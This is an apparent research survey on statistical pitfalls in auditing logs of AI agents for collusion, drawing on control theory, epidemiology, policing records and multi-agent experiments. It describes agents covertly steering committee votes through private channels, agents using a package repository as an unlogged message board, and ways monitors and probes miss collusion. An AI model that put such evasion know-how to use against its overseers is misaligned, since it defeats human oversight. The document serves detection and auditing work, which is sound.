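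Mahajan (2011), in *Optimal decentralized control of coupled subsystems with control sharing*, proves this for a broader case, in which the private information can change over time in response to everyone's actions. In this control engineering problem, several controllers run parts of one system and each sees only its own part. The result holds whatever strategies they use. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, obtain the same factorisation for players who pursue their own interests, such as advertisers in repeated auctions who see each other's past actions but not each other's valuations.

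Agents' habits are generally not independent given only a summary of the history, because a summary merges several histories. In the naming example, if both agents first chose style 1, each has habit 1 with probability 0.9, and both have it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the habits are independent. If the auditor knows only that the names matched, each agent has habit 1 with probability 0.5, but both have it with probability 0.41 instead of the 0.25 expected under independence. The summary mixes episodes where both agents probably have habit 1 with episodes where both probably have habit 0.

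In one of Mahajan's examples, two users share a radio channel. Packets arrive for each user independently, and each user can store one. If exactly one user transmits, the packet gets through. If both transmit, the packets collide and each user keeps its own. Given the full record of who transmitted when, the contents of the two stores are independent. But a log might naturally record only whether a packet got through. That would merge the cases where the first user transmitted with those where the second did, and the stores would appear to be related.

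Some summaries keep all the relevant information in a history. If the naming agents follow only their habits, the number of times each has chosen style 1 contains everything the history reveals about its habit. After ten rounds, there are 121 possible pairs of counts, compared with more than a million possible histories. Mahajan similarly replaces one belief about every combination of private states with a separate belief about each controller's state. For twenty yes/no traits, this requires twenty probabilities instead of about a million.

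### The imaginary coordinator

Mahajan's work builds on a method from *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012). The method divides what each controller knows into common information, which all controllers have, and local information, which only that controller has. A hypothetical coordinator sees only the common information. At each step, the coordinator gives every controller a rule for turning its local information into an action, and the controllers follow these rules.

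This turns a problem with many decision-makers into one with a single decision-maker. In the smallest example, two controllers share one yes/no observation, and each also has a private one. Each controller has 16 possible strategies, so a direct search must compare 256 pairs. The coordinator can handle each value of the shared observation separately, so it needs only 16 + 16 = 32 comparisons.

Nayyar and colleagues prove that any set of strategies in the original system has an equivalent coordinator, and that any coordinator has an equivalent set of strategies. The result applies even to agents whose designers have never heard of each other, so their behaviour could also have come from a central coordinator who saw what they all saw. If an auditor shows that a coordinator could have produced the logs, that is therefore not evidence for or against collusion.

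Their general theorem also keeps a joint belief about the environment and all the local information. In their model, every controller may observe the same hidden environment with its own noise, so the controllers' private observations can be related even given everything in shared memory. The simpler product form, which keeps a separate belief for each controller, needs Mahajan's stronger assumption that each controller has its own local state.

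### What breaks the result, and what it cannot detect

If two agents' next actions are still associated given the full history, at least one of the assumptions must be false. Collusion is one of several possible reasons.

The private traits may not have been independent at the start. Agents built on the same base model can share habits, and an unlogged difference between episodes, such as a change in the model version, can then change both agents' habits in the same way. Suppose a single coin flip sets the habit of both naming agents. The odds ratio between their second choices is then about 2 in episodes where the first names matched, even if the auditor conditions on both names, and about 21 where the first names differed.

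The agents may have an unlogged channel. *PROVE* (2026) recounts that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents used a package repository, a store from which programs download software, as their message board. If the log omits the repository, the history is incomplete. Mahajan notes that the result also fails if one subsystem's local state directly affects how another's develops. This would happen if one agent's private notes changed another's without leaving a logged trace.

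The agents may also have seen related evidence that is missing from the log, such as the same web page. *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (2020) studies a game in which the players' private observations all depend on one hidden quantity. The observations are independent given that quantity, but the players do not know it, so each has to estimate it. An auditor who also cannot see it would find the players' actions correlated.

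Finding no association after conditioning on the full history does not rule out collusion. Suppose two sellers agree before the first episode that each will copy the other's last price. The history then determines each seller's next price, so no association remains. If the agents instead choose a new secret plan in each episode, that plan is an unlogged common cause and can leave an association. Conditioning on the full history can therefore reveal hidden channels and changing secret plans, but it misses coordination through moves that everyone can see.

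Even where the assumptions hold, long episodes rarely repeat exactly, so an auditor cannot simply collect episodes with the same history and compare them.

### How epidemiologists handle the same problem

Epidemiologists have encountered this problem in patients whose treatment changes over time. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the example of zidovudine, an HIV drug. A patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, helps predict both whether the patient will receive the drug and whether the patient will survive. The count therefore confounds the effect of the next dose on survival, but earlier doses also affect the count. Epidemiologists call this *time-varying confounding* affected by past treatment.

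Igelström and colleagues explain that ordinary adjustment fails here because holding the intermediate variable fixed blocks the part of the earlier treatment's effect that passes through it, and can also open a collider path. Both problems arise for agents when A's first action influences B through the state.

From the 1980s onwards, James Robins developed a family of solutions called the *g-methods*, which account for how the intermediate variable responds to earlier treatment instead of holding it fixed. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) works through an invented group of 15,000 people who can receive a treatment at two times. Between the two times, each person either has or lacks a risk factor. Because the data are invented, the reader can see what would have happened to everyone under every treatment plan.

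The simplest g-method to calculate by hand is the *g-formula*. To find the risk of a bad outcome if nobody were ever treated, it takes three steps:

1. Among people who were untreated both times, calculate the risk separately for those with and without the risk factor. Here it is 90% and 30%.
2. Find how common the risk factor is among everyone who was untreated the first time. Here it is 60%.
3. Average the two risks using those shares: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%.

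People treated both times have an 80% risk if they have the risk factor and a 40% risk if they don't. Only 20% of those treated the first time have the risk factor, so the average risk is 48%. Treatment therefore lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, which is the true effect.

| Method | Risk if never treated | Risk if always treated | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the risk factor | 39% | 51% | 12 points higher |
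| Adjust for it in the ordinary way | 59% | 59% | none |
| G-formula | 66% | 48% | 18 points lower |

Ignoring the risk factor makes a helpful treatment look harmful. Among people untreated the first time, 90% of those with the risk factor received the treatment later, compared with 20% of those without it, so the people who were never treated were mostly the healthier ones.

Ordinary adjustment differs from the g-formula only in step 2, where it uses the whole group's 48% rate of the risk factor for both treatment plans. It therefore omits the benefit of preventing the risk factor. The collider problem also appears in the data. Among people without the risk factor, those who had received the first treatment would have had a 60% risk if never treated, compared with 30% for those who had not received it, so the two groups are not comparable even though they match on the risk factor.

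In *An Introduction to G Methods*, Naimi, Cole and Kennedy (2017) construct an example in which treatment raises the CD4 count by 50 cells per cubic millimetre. Ignoring the intermediate variable overestimates the effect at 60.9, and adjusting for it underestimates the effect at 42.6. All three of the main g-methods give 50.0.

Another of these methods is inverse probability weighting, which here weights each person by one divided by their chance of receiving the treatment they actually received. In Shinozaki and Suzuki's data, 630 people had the risk factor and were untreated both times. The chance of being untreated was 0.7 the first time and, for people like them, 0.1 the second time. Each of them therefore counts as 1/(0.7 × 0.1), or about 14.3, people, and the 630 count as 9,000. In the weighted data, the risk factor no longer predicts who receives the second treatment, and the method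 gives the same 66% and 48%.

In an audit, A's actions could serve as the treatment, the state as the risk factor, and B's last action as the outcome. The g-formula would then estimate how often B would act if A always took a particular action, compared with if A never took it. This measures A's influence on B, including influence that passes through the state, but it does not distinguish an agreement between them from B reacting to A.

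The assumptions are demanding. Naimi and colleagues require that nothing unmeasured confounds the treatment at either time. For agents, this means the log must contain every common cause of A's choices and B's later behaviour. They also require that, among people with the same history, some receive the treatment and some do not. An agent that always responds to the same history in the same way violates this condition, so its logs cannot show what would have happened if it had acted differently. To find out, an auditor might have to rerun the episode with the action changed.

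Analysts also have to use statistical models when histories are long, because even six treatment times allow 64 treatment plans. These models can be wrong. Shinozaki and Suzuki deliberately left an interaction out of their model of who receives the second treatment. Although the model included the right confounder, the estimated risk without treatment fell from 66% to 62.5%.

### Independent learners that end up charging high prices

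Agents can also reach an outcome that looks collusive without any agreement between them or any error by the auditor. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies pairs of simple learning programs called *bandit algorithms*. Each program repeatedly chooses among options, records the average reward from each, and balances trying options against using the best one so far. It has access only to its own choices and rewards, and has no information that a competitor exists.

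In each round, both programs choose a high or a low price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 1 and the other earns 0. If both charge the high price, each earns β, and if both charge the low price, each earns γ, where 0 < γ < β < 1. In a single round, a program earns more by charging the low price whatever the other does, but both earn more if both charge the high price than if both charge the low one.

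The price the programs learn to prefer depends on how often they happen to make the same choice. Suppose β is 0.8 and γ is 0.3. If the other program chooses at random, the high price earns 0.4 on average and the low price 0.65, so a program learns to prefer the low price. If the two always choose the same price, the high price earns 0.8 and the low price 0.3, so both learn to prefer the high price.

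The result therefore depends on how much randomness the learning rule contains:

- **Constant randomness.** Programs that always keep a fixed chance of choosing at random never settle on the high price in the long run.
- **Randomness that ends or fades.** These programs sometimes settle on the high price. If they explore at random for a fixed period and then commit to the better option, longer exploration makes this less likely.
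- **No randomness.** Two identical deterministic programs always end up preferring the high price. They start with the same history, so they make the same choice every time and never experience undercutting.

The programs need not be identical to end up favoring the high price. Douglas and colleagues simulated 73,000 games between deterministic learners with different exploration settings, and 41.3% ended with both preferring the high price. In another 71,000 games, one learner started up to 99 rounds before the other, and 37.7% ended the same way. The result for identical programs is a theorem about a simple game, but Douglas and colleagues also tested a more realistic market with 100 possible prices from 0 to 10, where competitive sellers would charge about 3. In that market, identical deterministic learners reached the maximum price when demand had no random variation, but generally charged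 less when it did.

The prices really are high, as reading every log would confirm, so this is not a selection artefact. Inferring an agreement would still be an error, because the learners have no shared plan and exchange no messages. They do not coordinate in the narrow sense, although using the same learning rule is a common cause of their behaviour. Douglas and colleagues conclude that banning algorithms from responding to competitors' prices would not be enough to prevent such outcomes.

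Even when the high prices are real, sorting episodes by outcome can create false evidence of secret signalling. This can happen with the programs that explore at random before committing to a price. Douglas and colleagues prove that a learner can prefer the high price only if its choices have been positively correlated with the other's. So whenever both programs try both prices and then commit to the high one, their exploratory choices will have tended to match, even though each chose at random. An auditor who looked only at the high-price episodes would see this matching and might mistake it for signalling, although exploratory choices match only half the time across all episodes.

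## What epidemiology and police records show about selected samples

Researchers who study people can sometimes measure collider bias directly by comparing a selected sample with the wider group it came from. None of the studies below involved AI agents, but hospitals, test centres, police files and volunteer studies select people much as monitors and outcomes select episodes.

### Hospital patients and flagged episodes

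*Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) examines whether hospital records can show that gallbladder disease contributes to diabetes. The imagined study compares how many patients with diabetes and how many with poor eyesight have gallbladder disease. The patients with poor eyesight serve as a control because eyesight has nothing to do with gallbladders.

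Berkson assumed that each disease sends people to hospital independently. Ostasiewicz (2020), in *Jak błędy i paradoksy mogą zapewnić miejsce w annałach nauki*, a Polish-language essay on Berkson's career, quotes his comparison of a person with two diseases to conjoined twins who have one disease each and both go to hospital if either needs to. If the separate chances of admission are p and q, the chance for someone with both diseases is p + q − pq.

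Suppose the chance of admission is 5% for diabetes, 15% for gallbladder disease and 20% for poor eyesight. Gallbladder disease then raises a diabetic's chance of admission from 5% to 19.25%, a factor of 3.85. It raises the chance for someone with poor eyesight from 20% to 32%, a factor of 1.6. Even if the diseases are unrelated in the town, the hospital's records will show an odds ratio of about 2.4 between diabetes and gallbladder disease.

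An auditor uses this design when comparing flagged data leaks with flagged budget overruns to see whether agents exchanged more messages before the leaks. If heavy messaging can raise a flag, the result depends partly on how likely leaks and overruns are to be flagged on their own.

Berkson's numbers were hypothetical, and Kraus (1954), in *The Use of Hospital Data in Studying the Association Between a Characteristic*, complained that nobody had tested the assumption behind them. Kraus worried that researchers had become too suspicious of hospital data, which then supplied most of the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Smoking puts people in hospital only by making them ill. Suppose 60% of people smoke, and smokers and non-smokers with the same disease are equally likely to be admitted. If there is no real link between smoking and lung cancer, 60% of both the hospital's lung cancer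 patients and the controls will smoke.

Kraus also showed how hospital data could hide a real link. In a second invented population, the odds ratio between smoking and lung cancer is 2.7. It falls to 0.95 in the hospital because the control patients have diseases that smoking also causes, which the researchers don't know. So the hospital studies were more likely to understate the danger of smoking than to show a danger that didn't exist. Ostasiewicz recounts that people still used Berkson's paradox to defend smoking, and that many regard Berkson's part in the dispute as his greatest failure. Auditors could make the same mistake if they dismiss real collusion as selection bias without checking whether the filter could have produced the pattern.

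Real data on Berkson's bias came three decades after Berkson's paper. In *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias*, Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues used household interviews in which random samples of people reported their illnesses and recent hospital stays. They could then compute the same odds ratio for everyone and for the hospital patients alone. *Bias in Analytic Research* (Sackett, 1979) reprints two of the comparisons, covering 2,784 people, of whom 257 had been in hospital in the previous six months. The table gives the share of each group that had been in hospital.

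| | Respiratory disease; disease of bones or organs of movement | Allergic or metabolic disease; fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 5 of 17 (29%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| First only | 15 of 207 (7%) | 21 of 136 (15%) |
| Second only | 18 of 184 (10%) | 27 of 127 (21%) |
| Neither | 219 of 2,376 (9%) | 208 of 2,508 (8%) |
| Odds ratio, everyone | 1.06 | 1.89 |
| Odds ratio, hospital patients | 4.06 | 0.37 |

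The first pair looks like false collusion and the second like false turn-taking. Both odds ratios are imprecise because the key groups contain only five people and one person. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.3 to 12 for the odds ratio of 4.06, and about 0.05 to 2.8 for the odds ratio of 0.37. The second interval includes the population's odds ratio of 1.89. Sackett also chose these two examples from several, so they show that the bias occurs in real records, but not how large it usually is.

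The first pair also casts doubt on the assumption that each condition sends people to hospital independently. If that were true, about 8% of those with both conditions would have been admitted, not 29%. The assumption matters because, as Peritz (1984) notes in *Berkson's bias revisited*, when it holds, the bias affects only the people selected. An auditor whose monitor has a separate, independent alarm for each agent could therefore trust the odds ratio among unflagged episodes, but not if the monitor responds to the agents in combination.

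The choice of comparison group can reverse a result. Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* describes a study of whether malaria makes children more prone to salmonella infection. Children with salmonella were less likely to have malaria than hospitalized children without bacterial infections (odds ratio 0.4), but more likely to have it than children with other bacterial infections (odds ratio 1.9). Malaria brings many children to hospital, so a control group of patients without bacterial infections is likely to include many who have malaria.

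Reviewing only failed runs is like studying disease only through autopsies. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* describes a well-known professor's report, based on autopsy data, that hardening of the arteries and cancer tended not to occur together. The essay's author and a physician used a simple numerical example to show that the diseases' different death rates alone could produce this pattern, even if the diseases were unrelated among the living.

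Auditors have a large advantage over doctors. Berkson saw no ready way to correct hospital figures without collecting "data which would themselves answer the primary question", which for a hospital means surveying the town. A platform that keeps its unflagged logs already has the equivalent data.

### People who could get a COVID-19 test

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, tests were scarce, and who got one depended on both job and symptoms. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, consider a simplified version of the British rules, in which only frontline health workers and people ill enough for hospital are tested. Health workers may well get more severe disease, because they are exposed to more virus. But among people with a test result, they appear to be protected from severe disease, because the only mild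 cases in the sample are theirs.

An invented example shows how strong this bias can be. Suppose 10% of 1,000 infected health workers become severely ill, compared with 5% of 10,000 other infected people. All the health workers are tested, but the other group's tests go to all 500 severe cases and only 500 of the 9,500 mild ones. Among those tested, 10% of health workers are severely ill, compared with 50% of the others, so health workers appear to have one-fifth the risk of severe illness when they actually have twice the risk.

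Glymour (2026) writes in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* that the protection of health workers appeared in early studies. Griffith and colleagues offer it as an illustration rather than a measurement, so it is good evidence of how the mechanism works but not of how much damage it did.

They also describe a real case in which researchers used reports from a British symptom-tracking app to study whether ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, made people more susceptible to the virus. In an early, smaller batch of data, the odds ratio between taking the drugs and having COVID-19 symptoms was above 4. In a later batch, people on the drugs were about twice as likely to report an infection. Among only the app users who had been tested, the drugs seemed mildly protective, though the evidence for any association was weak.

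Griffith and colleagues say the simplest explanation is that each sample selected people differently. Patients with heart disease or diabetes may be keener to use the app because they watch their health closely, and people with symptoms may be more likely to remember to report. But the direction of the bias is hard to predict, because the sickest people may be too ill to use the app. The app's researchers found that non-random participation could account for the whole association, but they did not show that it did.

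The closest match in an audit is a platform with uneven logging. Suppose it keeps every episode in which agents share a memory store, because those seem risky, but keeps other episodes only after something has gone wrong. Harm will be rarer in the shared-memory logs than in the rest, so sharing memory will look safe. Auditors have an advantage over the epidemiologists, who had to guess why people sought tests, because a platform's logging rule is usually written in its code.

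### People the police stopped

Police files resemble incident flags more closely than hospital records do, because someone decided that each case deserved attention. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, point out that the files omit people whom officers saw but didn't stop. If officers discriminate in choosing whom to stop, comparing how they treat the people they stopped can understate or hide discrimination.

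In a hypothetical city, officers have 1,000 encounters with white people and 1,000 with members of a minority. They stop everyone in the 100 encounters in each group that involve something serious. In the remaining 900 encounters in each group, they stop 100 white people and 400 members of the minority. They also use force 50% more often against the minority in the same circumstances.

| | White | Minority |
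|---|---|---|
| Serious stops | 100, force in 20% | 100, force in 30% |
| Minor stops | 100, force in 5% | 400, force in 7.5% |
| Force per stop | 12.5% | 12% |
| Force per encounter | 2.5% | 6% |

The files show almost equal treatment because the extra stops are mostly minor ones, in which officers seldom use force against anyone. Race and the seriousness of the situation both cause stops, which makes the stop a collider. The two are therefore related among the people stopped, even though they are unrelated on the street.

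The published replies disagree mainly about which question researchers should use the records to answer. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2022) defend a narrower question, whether discrimination entered a later decision about people already in the records. Researchers can answer it if the records contain everything else that influenced that decision. In the invented city, records that marked each stop as serious or minor would show that force was 50% more common against the minority in both kinds of stop. Knox and colleagues regard such assumptions as strong and untestable. Their objection seems right for police work, since officers see a good deal that they never record.

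In *A Note on Post-Treatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing*, Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2022) prefer to study all encounters, not only stops. They multiply the ratio of the rates of force among people stopped by the ratio of the stop rates. Here that gives 0.96 × 2.5 = 2.4, which matches the true ratio of 6% to 2.5%. The ratio of the stop rates has to come from outside the police files.

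A monitor can behave like these officers. If it flags pairs of agents built on the same base model on weaker evidence than other pairs, its flagged cases will include many trivial ones involving those pairs, making them look less collusive than they are. Nobody can replay a street encounter, but an auditor can rerun the monitor's code on the episodes it passed and count how often it flags each kind of pair.

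### Small babies and failed runs

Babies born to smokers die more often than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight, those born to smokers die *less* often. For decades, this suggested to some people that smoking might protect small babies. Hernández-Díaz, Schisterman and Hernán (2006), in *The Birth Weight "Paradox" Uncovered?*, proposed collider bias as the explanation. Smoking lowers birth weight, but so do other things, such as birth defects, and some of those are much more dangerous. A small baby whose mother did not smoke is more likely to be small for one of these more dangerous reasons.

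This can happen even if smoking harms every kind of baby. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that smokers and non-smokers each have 10,000 babies. Each group includes 100 babies with a serious defect, all of them small. The defect kills 20% of those born to non-smokers and 25% of those born to smokers. Another 400 of the non-smokers' babies are small for milder reasons, and 1% of them die. Smoking raises the number of babies who are small for milder reasons to 900 and their death rate to 2%. Among all small babies, 24 of 500 die in the non-smoking group (4.8%), compared with 43 of 1,000 in the smoking group (4.3%).

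An auditor who studies only failed runs could make the same mistake. Suppose a private channel between two agents wastes time and causes many harmless failures, but also makes sabotage a little more common. Most failures with the channel open will be harmless, so among failed runs the channel may seem to protect against sabotage.

Birth weight comes before the death that doctors want to explain, whereas task success is often the last thing in a log. Sorting runs by failure still links sabotage to the failure's other causes, because sabotage comes before the failure it causes. The more useful difference is that an auditor can often rerun a task from the same prompt and random seed with the channel closed, while a doctor can't repeat a pregnancy without the cigarettes. Reruns have limits, since a live market or website will not return to its earlier state, and a capable agent may notice that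 it is in a rerun.

### Volunteers and agents that join a channel

UK Biobank, a large British health study, invited about nine million people aged 40 to 69, and about 500,000 took part. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) reports that 11% of participants smoked, compared with 19% of the general population, and 17% had no educational qualifications, compared with 25%. If not smoking and having qualifications each make people more likely to take part, the study's data will distort the relationship between smoking and education.

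Munafò and colleagues measured a distortion of this kind in the British mother-and-child study that Gkatzionis and colleagues also used. A sub-study of 1,018 mothers and their children included only pairs who had given DNA samples at several ages. Smokers were less likely to be included (odds ratio 0.59), and mothers with degrees were more likely (1.86). A genetic score for smoking was unrelated to having a degree in the full study (odds ratio 1.01), but in the sub-study the odds ratio was 1.20 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.41). The odds ratio between smoking itself and having a degree also rose, from 0.45 to 0.61. The shifts are modest and the sub-study is small, so chance may have contributed, but both shifts are in the direction expected from selection.

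They also simulated a population of nine million in which a genetic score had no relation to an outcome. The score was correlated with a trait, and both the trait and the outcome influenced who joined a sample of about 500,000. With the strongest effects they tried, all 100 simulated studies found a statistically significant association, though none existed in the population. On average, a rise of one standard deviation in the score appeared to change the outcome by only 0.008 standard deviations. With the weakest effects, 97 of the 100 studies found no significant association. An auditor with half a million episodes is likely to find false associations that are highly significant but too small to matter.

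Selection can also hide a large effect. Weisskopf, Sparrow and colleagues (2015), in *Biased Exposure–Health Effect Estimates from Selection in Cohort Studies*, studied lead in the bones of 835 men from a long-running Boston study. That study had admitted only men without heart disease, high blood pressure or other chronic illness, so men whom lead had already harmed were less likely to enter. In the ordinary analysis, men with the most lead died of blocked heart arteries at twice the rate of men with the least. When the researchers tried to correct for the selection, the estimated ratio rose to 5.2, with an interval from 1.6 to 16.8, so the size of the correction is very uncertain.

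Agents that find and join a shared channel are volunteers too. Some may join because they are stuck, and others because they explore widely. If either trait is enough to make an agent join, the stuck agents in the channel will be less exploratory on average than the others there, even if the two traits are unrelated among all agents. An auditor might mistake this pattern for a division of labour in which some agents explore and others ask for help.

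The comparison with UK Biobank no longer holds once agents join a channel, because they read each other's messages, whereas Biobank volunteers rarely meet. The agents' later actions may therefore be related through both selection and real influence. The auditor could separate the two by granting access to the channel at random. Sackett gives a medical example of how randomisation can change a result. Among heart attack survivors, 7 of the 66 who took part in an exercise programme had another attack, compared with 18 of the 64 who did not, an odds ratio of 0.30. When researchers assigned exercise at random to a different group of survivors, the odds ratio was 1.28, with no sign of a benefit. The first result probably reflects confounding by health more than collider bias, but randomisation deals with both.

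### How much the bias matters in practice

Epidemiologists generally used to assume that collider bias was weak, according to *selection bias 2* (2017), a short reading guide from the Society for Epidemiologic Research. The guide credits the birth-weight work with showing that the bias could reverse the sign of an association. Munafò and colleagues had argued in earlier papers that selection would do little harm to genetic studies, and they ran their simulations to revisit that view.

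Much of the disagreement comes from treating different causal structures as the same. Banack and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, which found that the bias can be as large as ordinary confounding when the exposure and the outcome both directly affect selection. The earlier estimates of under 5% apply to the structure that produces the least bias, in which both are connected to selection only indirectly.

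Banack and colleagues calculate the most that selection could distort a risk ratio when the exposure affects selection directly and a hidden cause affects both selection and the outcome. If the hidden cause triples both the chance of selection and the risk of the outcome, among exposed and unexposed people alike, the observed risk ratio can be at most 3.2 times the true one. If it quadruples them, the limit is 5.2, and if it doubles them, the same formula gives 1.8. The actual error may be far smaller, especially if the hidden cause is rare.

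The same filter can also bias one comparison but not another. *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* examined risk factors for tears in the rotator cuff, a group of shoulder tendons. When the researchers required the healthy controls to have had a scan, type 1 diabetes was so overrepresented among the controls that it seemed to protect against tears. The same requirement did not bias the results for body mass index. A filter that did not bias one audit may therefore still bias an audit of a different pair of actions.

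When auditors sort episodes by a flag that both agents' actions help cause, they create the arrangement in which Greenland found the largest bias, so the low figures from epidemiology are less reassuring than they might seem. Even then, the error can be close to zero if the two effects on the flag multiply, as the earlier formula shows.

### The obesity paradox, where the explanation is itself in dispute

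Among people with some chronic diseases, such as heart disease or diabetes, obese patients often live longer than thinner ones. The collider explanation is similar to the one for small babies: obesity is one cause of heart disease, so a thin patient is more likely to have the disease for some other reason, which may be deadlier. OUPblog's *The deconstruction of paradoxes in epidemiology* (2014) treats the question as settled and calls the benefits of obesity in diabetics "non-existent". In *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox* (2016), Sperrin, Candlish and colleagues disagree that selection is enough to explain the pattern.

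Suppose obesity really raises heart patients' risk of death by 20%, but a study finds that it lowers the risk by 20%. For collider bias to explain the difference, selection must have distorted the risk ratio by a factor of 1.5. By the formula for the ceiling, a hidden cause that is equally strong throughout must then raise both the chance of heart disease and the risk of death by at least 75%, in obese and thin people alike. Smoking might be strong enough, but researchers can measure it and adjust for it. After that adjustment, the explanation requires another cause that is about as strong and missing from the data.

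Showing that a collider is present does not rule out other explanations. Serious illness makes people lose weight, so some thin patients may be thin because they are dying. Extra reserves might also help a patient survive a long illness, in which case part of the apparent benefit is real.

An auditor who finds that two agents seem to avoid each other in flagged episodes faces a similar problem. The agents may really be taking turns, or the filter may have created the pattern. To blame the filter, the auditor has to show that the agents' actions affect the flag strongly enough to produce the pattern. This is easier to settle for agents than for obesity, because the auditor usually wants to know whether the agents coordinate in general, and a random sample of all episodes bears directly on that. A cardiologist wants to know what obesity does to people who already have heart disease, which data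 on the general population cannot show.

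## Experiments in which the true colluders are known

Researchers who simulate collusion choose which agents collude, so they can check an audit method's findings against the truth. They can also see how those findings change when an analyst sorts runs by outcome.

### A vote that gives away the answer

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees of three to eight agents. Each committee discussed a case in public for four rounds and then voted between two options, a fair one that the evidence supported and a "target". In 1,000 episodes, one or more members received private instructions to steer the group towards the target without anyone noticing. Groups of two or more colluders also had a private channel. An attempt counted as successful if every colluder voted for the target, which happened in 412 of these episodes. Another 1,900 episodes contained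 no collusion, though many resembled it. In some, members compared notes privately for honest reasons, and in others they received the colluders' instructions but refused.

Two measures describe how well a detector does on such data. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen collusive episode higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of honest episodes that the detector wrongly flags. Mohsin and Rahman mostly report how much collusion a detector catches when this rate is 1%, which here allows 19 false alarms.

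After the vote, a rule that flags any episode in which someone voted for the target has an AUROC of 0.990, without using anything the agents said. The rule catches every successful attempt, because success means that every colluder voted for the target, and it raises few false alarms, because members of honest committees seldom vote that way. Before the vote, it catches nothing. Two language models that judged the public conversation each had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote, but only 0.67 before it.

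An earlier benchmark has the same weakness. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. Mohsin and Rahman reran the published code on that benchmark's main committee tasks and reproduced an AUROC of 1.00. But those tasks also score each episode after the vote, so it is hard to tell how much of the result reflects signs of collusion rather than the votes.

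In a second task, review boards decide whether to merge a flawed code change, and honest boards sometimes approve it too. The vote rule still has an AUROC of 0.98, but it catches only 15% of collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate. A rule can have a high AUROC and still raise too many false alarms to be useful. For example, a yes/no rule that flags every colluding board and 4% of honest ones has an AUROC of 0.98, but it raises four times as many false alarms as a 1% limit allows. False alarms matter more than the AUROC to an auditor with thousands of mostly honest logs.

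### Why leakage is not collider bias

Mohsin and Rahman call this error *outcome leakage*. The vote determines which episodes count as successful collusion, and the detector also has access to it. Collider bias is related, since both errors come from careless use of something the agents produced together. But leakage makes a detector look better than it is, while collider bias distorts the association between the agents' actions. Leakage can occur even with a single colluder, when there is no association to distort.

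Deleting the votes from the logs removes leakage, but it doesn't remove collider bias if the auditor has already used the votes to decide which logs to keep.

Mohsin and Rahman stop the leakage by scoring each episode before the vote, and they stop the selection by counting every attempt, whether or not it succeeded. Because they make both changes together, we cannot tell from the judges' fall from 0.97 to 0.67 how much each one contributed.

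### What disappears with the failed attempts

Counting only successful attempts makes collusion without public advocacy look rarer than it is. No colluder argued for the target in public before the vote in 57% of all committee attempts, compared with only 19% of successful ones. These percentages imply roughly the following counts.

| | Succeeded | Failed | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colluder argued publicly for the target | 334 | 96 | 430 |
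| No colluder did | 78 | 492 | 570 |
| Share with no public argument | 19% | 84% | 57% |

Colluders made their case openly in 81% of successful attempts but in only 43% of all attempts. An auditor who studied only the successes would conclude that colluders usually argue in the open, and might decide that monitoring public messages is enough. But even the best detector Mohsin and Rahman could build from every member's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. One likely reason is that members of some honest committees also argue for the target.

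Success here depends on the colluders' own votes, not on whether they persuaded anyone else. An agent that ignored its instructions would both stay silent about the target and vote for the fair option, so the table does not show that arguing in public makes collusion succeed.

Dropping the failures also hides the difference between receiving an instruction to collude and acting on it. In successful attempts the colluders did both, so a detector that recognises only the instruction looks as good as one that recognises the decision to follow it. Mohsin and Rahman's strongest probe flagged 90% of the episodes in which colluders acted on the instruction, but also 59% of those in which they neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. A probe trained by the method of Rose and colleagues could not distinguish colluders from agents that had received the same instruction and refused it (AUROC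 0.46).

Most of these figures come from one fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, and from agents that the researchers had instructed to collude. Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance on another group's episodes, in which agents had begun to collude without instructions. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89 on those episodes, because the agents discussed the collusion in plain words.

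### Scoring every run against a standard set in advance

Researchers can avoid sorting runs by their results if they score every run against a standard that doesn't depend on how the run turned out. Nakamura and colleagues' Colosseum framework uses tasks in which the whole team gets one score. In one task, each agent claims a software ticket. The score rises with the number and priority of the tickets claimed, and falls with the cost of the work and with duplicate claims. The researchers know every agent's skills and costs, so they can work out the best possible score. The *regret* of a run is the gap between that score and the one the team achieved.

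Regret alone does not reveal collusion, because incompetent teams have it too. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also calculate how much more each agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. If the agents outside a suspected coalition each missed out on six points on average, and its members on two, the *coalition advantage* is the difference of four points. Separately, a language model scores the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

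The main experiment covered 19 models. In half the runs, two randomly chosen agents had a private channel, which the researchers presented in the same way as the public one. The other runs used the same random seeds without the channel. Adding the channel raised the message score by 0.51 on average (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the agents' actions may not have changed in the coalition's favour. Eleven of the 19 models showed some increase in advantage, which is about as many as would be expected by chance.

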